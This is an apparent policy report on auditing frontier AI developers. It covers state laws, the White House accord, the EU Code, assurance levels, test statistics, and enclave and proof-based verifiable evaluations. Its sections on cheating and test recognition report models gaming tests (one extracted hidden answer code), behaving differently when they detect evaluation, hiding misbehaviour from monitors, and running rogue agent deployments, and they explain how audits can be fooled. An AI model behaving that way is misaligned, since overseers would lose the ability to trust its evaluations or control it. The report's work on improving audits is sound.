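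The three states' laws are similar in most other respects. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and all three require incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, since the most advanced developers will operate in all of these states. For audits, the Illinois act alone may be enough, because it requires covered developers to put their audit reports on their websites, where regulators and customers elsewhere can read them.

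Several other measures deal with who may act as an auditor, including the FRONTIER Act in Congress, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and Virginia's HB 797.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access gives officials time to test a model or prepare defences against it, but it is not an audit, because nobody has to check the developer's claims or report on its practices.

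The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, includes outside scrutiny. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, including a page for signatures, that sets out four layers of control.

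The first layer is a set of internal controls. They monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. In the second layer, an internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls work. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

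On paper, the third layer is more ambitious than the Illinois audit, because the auditor should report a filter that fails even if staff followed every procedure for it. But "working" could also mean only that staff operate the control as the company intended, and the signatories are free to read it that way.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it formalises industry self-regulation and refers vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

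A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force has the job of making the accord more definite. It adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run its working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the first meeting, where the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

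The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3, after the task force met with the six signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on board review is softer. According to the White House statement, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance.

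Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. If Larkfield had signed, an auditor who started work on January 2 might find it still deciding what its controls should achieve. The early start could help if the auditor pointed out gaps while they were still easy to fill. It could also draw the auditor into designing the controls, which would make the auditor a poor judge of them later.

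Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the White House did not set a date for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31, announce that it had kept its promise, and receive its first report in 2028. None of the published deadlines is for publishing a report, and reports under the accord go to the board.

The December statement also describes the auditor's job differently. In September the auditor or evaluator was to assess whether controls were working, but in December the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring suggests continuous observation of the model, which is closer to the internal team's work, while an assessment of controls would end in a conclusion the board could act on. A company could reasonably hire quite different organisations for these two jobs.

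The accord also does not require assessors to be auditors in the ordinary sense. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and so would gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. The gap is real, despite her commercial interest. One signatory could give a team access to unreleased models and unedited reasoning for three months, while another could pay a consultancy to read its policies for a week.

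Anthropic and OpenAI may already have kept this part of their promise, since METR and other outside assessors work inside both companies. That depends on whether an embedded evaluator counts as an "external auditor", and the White House has not announced a test for this. The end-of-year deadline might have more effect on companies with no such arrangement, even if the only immediate result is a contract.

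If Congress or a federal agency turned the accord into binding rules with an audit equivalent to the one Illinois requires, the state could accept those rules in place of its own. The accord would not qualify in its present form because it does not require anything.

### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not require an outsider to do the evaluating. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

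That detail comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although it has promised the White House that it will use an external auditor.

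Under the Code, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. They need expertise in the risk in question, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security, and the developer must give them enough access, information and time to do the work. The Code allows two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe model.** The developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable.
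- **No evaluator available.** The developer may go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find anyone qualified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception sensibly spares developers a full outside evaluation for every minor update, but the developer makes the initial judgement that two models are similar. The second exception could become important because few people do this work. Suppose Larkfield asked for biologists who could start within a month, and every suitable group was busy with a larger company. Under the Code, Larkfield could release Lark after its own tests without waiting for an evaluator to become free, as long as it had searched properly and allowed for the missing evidence.

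The Code's evaluators examine models, while the Illinois auditor examines records and management, and neither has to do the other's work. A company that sells in both places may therefore need two kinds of outsider, and neither would be carrying out the whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model without the developer's invitation if the developer has not supplied enough information to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. In Illinois and under the accord, by contrast, the company chooses the examiner.

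Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. In Illinois, the same company would face a penalty of at most $1 million for skipping its first audit.

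## How much confidence can an audit give?

Two developers could both announce that an independent auditor had found no serious problems, even if one auditor spent three weeks sending questions to a model and the other spent a year reading the company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to help readers tell such audits apart. A level grades how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, so an audit could have a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

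| Level | Length of the work | Access | Ready when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, at most a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
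| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, record and relevant employee | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

### What auditors could find at each level

At AAL-1, Larkfield's auditors would send requests to several versions of Lark, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, and test it with its filters off. They would run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, try for a while to break the safeguards, and interview a few key employees. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that Lark could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This work would expose dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between Larkfield's policies and its paperwork. But the auditors would take most of what Larkfield told them on trust.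 They would miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, a rule that staff ignore, or a model that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues concede that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They would rerun a sample of Larkfield's own tests, including some of the 200 biology questions, and compare statistical "signatures" to confirm that customers are using the model they examined. They would look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They would also compare release checklists and records of decisions with what staff in several departments say happens. They could then report that they had reproduced the 54 per cent score and that Larkfield had followed its release rule. Auditors at this level can catch carelessness and cherry-picked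 results. But they still assume that the records they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model, and reviews big decisions, such as training runs and exceptions to safety rules, as the company makes them. Someone other than Larkfield has to pay for the audit. The auditors might conclude that Larkfield's computing records rule out an undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They should detect most concealment, but could still be fooled if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded. A very suspicious reader would still not rely on their conclusion when the stakes were extremely high.

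AAL-4 is for that reader. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, for uses such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would inspect Larkfield's data centres at short notice, take some of its chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The teams could conclude that Larkfield had kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning Lark for dangerous abilities, even assuming it had tried to cheat. They could still miss a method of evasion that nobody had thought of, or an unknown flaw in the cryptography protecting the records.

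Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Costs rise steeply at the higher levels.

### Have the dates held?

Work close to AAL-1 is now fairly routine at Anthropic. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies, so the test was narrower than an audit.

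The date for AAL-2 has been only partly met. By mid-2026, the closest attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and told it a great deal about how they used and monitored AI internally. As AAL-2 would require, METR assessed the companies' internal use of AI and did not tie the work to a product release. But the assessment window was one month, METR relied heavily on information the companies chose to supply, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing.

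METR completed a deeper assessment at Anthropic in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it lasted eleven weeks, ended on October 29 and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The assessment resembled AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The January estimate was therefore a few months too early for one company and one question, and much too early for a general audit of the leading developers.

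AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which is part of what AAL-3 requires, but an AAL-3 auditor would also need to monitor every major training run and deployment continuously. Brundage and colleagues said both later dates depended on significant investment starting soon.

Anthropic's August risk report also provides some evidence that deeper access changes what an assessor concludes. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a doubling and it called a larger speedup plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of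 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor who had seen only the public version would have had less reason to question it.

Another METR team reviewed a different section of the same report with much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's internal report, called their review "relatively lightweight", and noted that the company could have vetoed it. Both reviews carry METR's name, so a reader who skipped the notes on access might trust them equally. A label such as AAL-1 or AAL-2 at the top of each review would help readers see the difference.

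METR was still uncertain after getting access. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The public has less evidence than METR had, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An assurance level describes what the auditor saw, and readers of the redacted report have to trust the auditor about some of it.

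### Four abstraction errors

Even auditors with excellent access can examine the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which a correct judgement about one part of a company misleads people about the whole.

Auditors may see only a developer's best-behaved system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and in limited internal use. It failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public products during that period could have written an accurate and favourable report without knowing the model existed.

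A company may change its settings after the audit. Suppose Larkfield, to save money, starts sending evening requests to a smaller version of Lark with a looser filter. The audit report remains accurate for the larger version, but evening users are getting a version the auditors never tested. AAL-2 auditors, who check that the model they examined is the one in use, might notice this if they happened to sample evening traffic.

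Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. An auditor could have tested one agent thoroughly in isolation and still learned little about what some 700 agents could do together once they had found a way to exchange messages.

A company can also secure its product but not its model weights. Larkfield might hire professional hackers to attack its customer service for a month and pass easily, even though dozens of its researchers could copy Lark's weights onto a USB stick.

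### What 300 clean trials show

Now suppose the auditors have the right model with the right settings. They want to know whether Lark deletes files without permission when it works on customers' computers. They give it 300 ordinary office tasks, and it never does.

If Lark's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − p)^300. When p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is lower for higher failure rates. So after 300 clean trials, the auditors can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. For any clean run, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate bound.

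If customers give Lark a million tasks a day, an upper bound of one per cent allows for up to 10,000 unauthorised deletions daily. The true number may be zero, but the test can't reliably distinguish zero from several thousand. A model that deleted files without authorisation once in every 200 tasks would have a 22 per cent chance of passing, and would then make about 5,000 unauthorised deletions a day. To bring the upper bound down to ten a day, the auditors would need 300,000 clean trials.

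Even the 1 per cent bound assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. If the auditors wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times, the repeats might add very little information, and the bound could be closer to 10 per cent. The auditors' folders may also have been tidy, and Lark may delete files only when it finds six copies of the same spreadsheet. The bound would be useless against a malicious user, who chooses requests deliberately and keeps trying until one works.

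### Is the science good enough for a standard?

Many experts doubt that evaluations are mature enough to support an auditing standard, and recent research supports their doubts. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most reported scores without even the simple arithmetic above.

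Benchmarks also often fail to measure what they are supposed to measure. Almost half of the definitions the reviewers found were contested, often including definitions in safety research, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. Larkfield's textbook questions about microbiology have the same weakness.

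Thirty-eight per cent of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions have appeared in a model's training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. Contamination would make Lark look more dangerous on a test of biological knowledge but safer on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, so an auditor could not correct for it by always assuming that Lark is more dangerous than its scores suggest.

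This review is a poor guide to the best current practice because it covers academic benchmarks, while auditors often use private tests. Its experts also sometimes disagreed when two of them read the same paper. But specialists with private tests have trouble too. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400.

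METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion was probably reasonable, but it relied on the company's own figures where an independent measurement would have been most useful.

Models' abilities are hard to measure even without cheating. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' results by up to 20 per cent and affected older models less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most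 relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Auditors are therefore least able to measure the newest models, which people most want audited.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit may mislead if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects some of the evidence. Researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that training a model not to scheme reduced its covert behaviour but also made it more aware of its situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at detecting tests.

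Models do not always say when they have noticed a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned a test in their visible reasoning, but treats this as a lower bound on how often they noticed one. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in situations designed to tempt it. Researchers at Transluce reported in August that models' behaviour also depended on who seemed to be asking. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

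It is still unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts audit results. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The gap may partly reflect the tasks, since a test is easier to spot when the danger is obvious. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, then did the hazardous pouring anyway. Overall, *SayDo* found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect of changing test awareness varied between models, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount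 from every good result.

### Results that expire

Some audit findings are out of date by the time they are published. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which included observations from September 23. In the summary, METR referred readers to its larger assessment of Anthropic, published four days earlier, which drew on much more internal information.

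In its spring *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. An annual audit, such as the one Illinois will require, could therefore leave readers relying on a conclusion that its auditors would no longer defend.

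Some established rule-makers have decided to wait before issuing guidance on generative and agentic AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the 2026 revision of guidance from what it calls the most mature discipline in risk management leaves out both, because the technology is too new and changes too fast.

### A standard without a pass mark

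All this is a strong argument against a standard that declares a particular score safe, but a much weaker one against rules for how auditors work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to write down their questions and criteria for success before they see any results, and to record enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. Developers would promise not to train on the auditors' tests. Auditors could plant distinctive "canary" data in the tests to help them detect later whether a developer had broken that promise. People can adopt these rules without agreeing on whether 60 per cent is a safe limit for Lark.

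Rules can also prevent a system from seeming to pass an audit when the auditor knows too little about it. In the prototype by Kim and colleagues, the lowest of four ratings means the assessors did not have enough access to judge. If any stage of a system's development and use gets that rating, the whole system gets it, so Larkfield could not hide a bad training process behind excellent customer support.

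But good procedure does not make a bad test valid. Larkfield's auditors could register their plan, keep their questions secret and repeat every trial, and still get a worthless number because Lark recognised the test. For this reason, *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit protocol called TRACE, which produces a restricted claim about a model instead of a score. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a given test, and an auditor could report that measurement beside the result.

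A restricted claim about Lark might read: "This version, with its standard filters and no web access, deleted no files without permission in 300 tasks based on customer requests from June. We could not rule out that it recognised that it was being tested." A hospital deciding whether to give Lark access to its records would learn more from this claim than from a certificate.

The claim should also state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse, or drop to a lower grade, when an important condition changes. If Larkfield gave Lark web access, the claim about deleted files would lapse until someone had checked again. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and experts have not agreed on an answer. Larkfield may adjust Lark every few days, and if every adjustment cancelled the audit, the company would almost never have a valid one. If only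 a new model cancelled it, Larkfield could loosen the filters all year and the audit would still count as valid.

Continuous monitoring would make that decision less important. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and using automatic tools to detect changes in a model's behavior. Monitoring also makes it less likely that a model will recognize it is being tested, because the model is doing real work. Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because examining random interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

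OpenAI has tried a compromise, described in AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), in which it replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to a new model before release. OpenAI says this improved its risk estimates and made models less likely to recognise the test. An auditor could use the same method if the developer shared the conversations, though past conversations are of limited help in predicting how people will use abilities that no earlier model had.

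Monitoring is also less reliable if models learn to avoid it. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed. METR said it might worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehavior. METR thought ordinary tests before release could not show whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehavior, and that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

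## How can an outsider check that an evaluation was run as claimed?

Even if the 200 biology questions are good, Larkfield's 54 per cent could be wrong. Larkfield may have tested the wrong version of Lark or reported only the lowest of several scores. It may have limited Lark to short answers in the test, while customers let it reason for ten minutes. The questions may have leaked, so that staff could train Lark to fail them. Or somebody may have typed a lower number into the report.

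*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a frontier developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. It also cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Companies that host other developers' models sometimes change them. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), researchers checked services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third deviated from the original weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, compressing the weights or cutting the time a model spends reasoning. Honest mistakes can also produce false results, for example when an engineer loads the wrong file.

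A verifiable evaluation lets an outsider confirm which model was tested, on which test and with what result, without relying on the developer's word.

### From a sealed test to a signed result

Larkfield and its auditor start by writing down the questions, the settings, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the analysis. If the auditor wants to keep the questions secret, it can publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even a comma gives a different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the questions, or write other questions that give the same string. If the auditor later dropped ten awkward questions, the file would no longer match the published hash.

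Larkfield then commits to a model by publishing a hash of Lark's weights. The hash reveals nothing useful about Lark, but it prevents Larkfield from later passing off another model as the one it committed to. The hash should also cover the filters, the hidden instructions that Lark receives before each conversation, and the limits on its reasoning, because Larkfield could change any of these without changing the weights.

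So far, Larkfield has only promised to run the file it hashed. The test therefore has to run somewhere that neither side can interfere with, usually an enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Larkfield sends in its model and the auditor sends its questions, both encrypted. The enclave calculates both hashes itself, runs the test and releases only what the two sides have agreed to.

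The enclave also signs a record that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. If someone at Larkfield later changed the result from 62 to 54, the signature would no longer match the record. The parties add the record to a tamper-evident log, in which each entry depends on a hash of the earlier ones, so nobody can alter or remove an old entry without detection. Web browsers have relied on similar logs for years to spot fraudulent website certificates.

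But a log doesn't show runs that nobody entered. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off, so the log should record the start of every run as well as its result. If it showed five starts and one score, Larkfield would have to account for the other four runs.

Later, the auditor checks that customers are getting the tested model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol that includes this step in *Attestable Audits*. Customers' requests go to an enclave that loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's hash. Each answer comes back with a signed record linking the model, the request, the answer and the audit result. A customer could show that record to a regulator if the audited model behaved badly.

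If Larkfield corrects even one trivial fault in Lark, the hash check will fail, and the auditor will learn that the model is different but not whether it is more dangerous.

### How enclaves prove what they are running

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each enclave chip. The chip uses them to create a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a second key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. This second key disappears when the enclave stops.

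Attestation is how the enclave proves what software it is running. The chip records the hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the full list. The auditor sends a fresh random number, which must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The auditor compares the hashes with those of software it has already inspected, and sends its questions only if all the hashes match. The auditor or someone it trusts must also be able to rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hashes. Otherwise the auditor would know that the software had not changed, but not what it did.

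Larkfield might not want to show the auditor all the code that runs Lark, since some of it is a trade secret. But hidden code could copy the auditor's questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, while a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

Someone who trusts an enclave is trusting the chip manufacturer and the company that owns the computer not to conspire against them. This is much safer than trusting the developer alone, but it still carries risk. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for instance by measuring side effects of the computation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia, which makes the H100 chips in the main trials, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises. An auditor would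 therefore be wise to use a computer outside Larkfield's buildings.

### What the trials have shown

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a first trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with Anthropic and what was then the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential test. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the original.

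The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a joint test and run it on an H100 enclave. But neither had anything to lose if the protection failed, and the model's design was visible to the other side. OpenMined later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the trial had missed the central milestone of protecting both sides' real secrets.

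Schnabl and colleagues used a larger model but weaker hardware. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. The same kind of processor without an enclave cost $2.61, so doing without a GPU raised the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave then more than doubled it.

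Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full-precision version on the GPU. Their protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but the two may still score differently. If Larkfield tested a compressed Lark for knowledge of biological weapons, the signed score could be genuine and still make the full model look safer than it is.

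Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. One evaluator was AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works. It used questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about harmful content.

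This time both sides had real secrets to protect, which is a substantial advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had argued that existing methods were particularly poor at protecting evaluators' secrets. A reader who does not trust Google would still have reservations, because Google made the model, owned the computers and ran the service that checked and signed the attestation. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with public software, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Trask and colleagues disclose all of these gaps, though they all work for organisations that took part. The pilot is good evidence that an evaluator can keep its test out of a developer's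 training data, but weaker evidence that the evaluator does not need to trust the developer.

The model was also small and not new. Its model card dates from July 2025 (Google, 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* shows that the company has since produced at least two later versions. The model ran on a single GPU, whereas the largest models need many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues plan to test multiple GPUs next, but the 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal secrets about a model. Enclaves of this kind are also unavailable on some chips that developers use, including, according to Song, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

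Computing time is a minor problem by comparison. Both the 2024 and 2026 teams cite Nvidia's estimate that enclave protection slows an H100 chip by less than 5 per cent. Getting people to agree was the slow part in both years, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

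### Proof without trusted hardware

With a zero-knowledge proof, Larkfield could prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the weights, and the auditor would not need to trust any chip. Larkfield would first commit to the weights, then turn the model's calculations into a huge set of equations and compute a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The auditor could check the proof in far less time than it took to produce.

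An outsider can use random challenges to check a model's computation with less work than repeating it. Much of that computation consists of adding up very long lists of numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random challenge, and a prover who has cheated is overwhelmingly likely to give an inconsistent answer at some point.

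Producing the proof is much harder, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Recent systems are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Solberg reports can handle a Llama model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

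| Prototype | Method | Model | Running time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined trial (2024) | GPU enclave | GPT-2 | 28 min 3 s, mostly human approval | Under 5%, by Nvidia's estimate |
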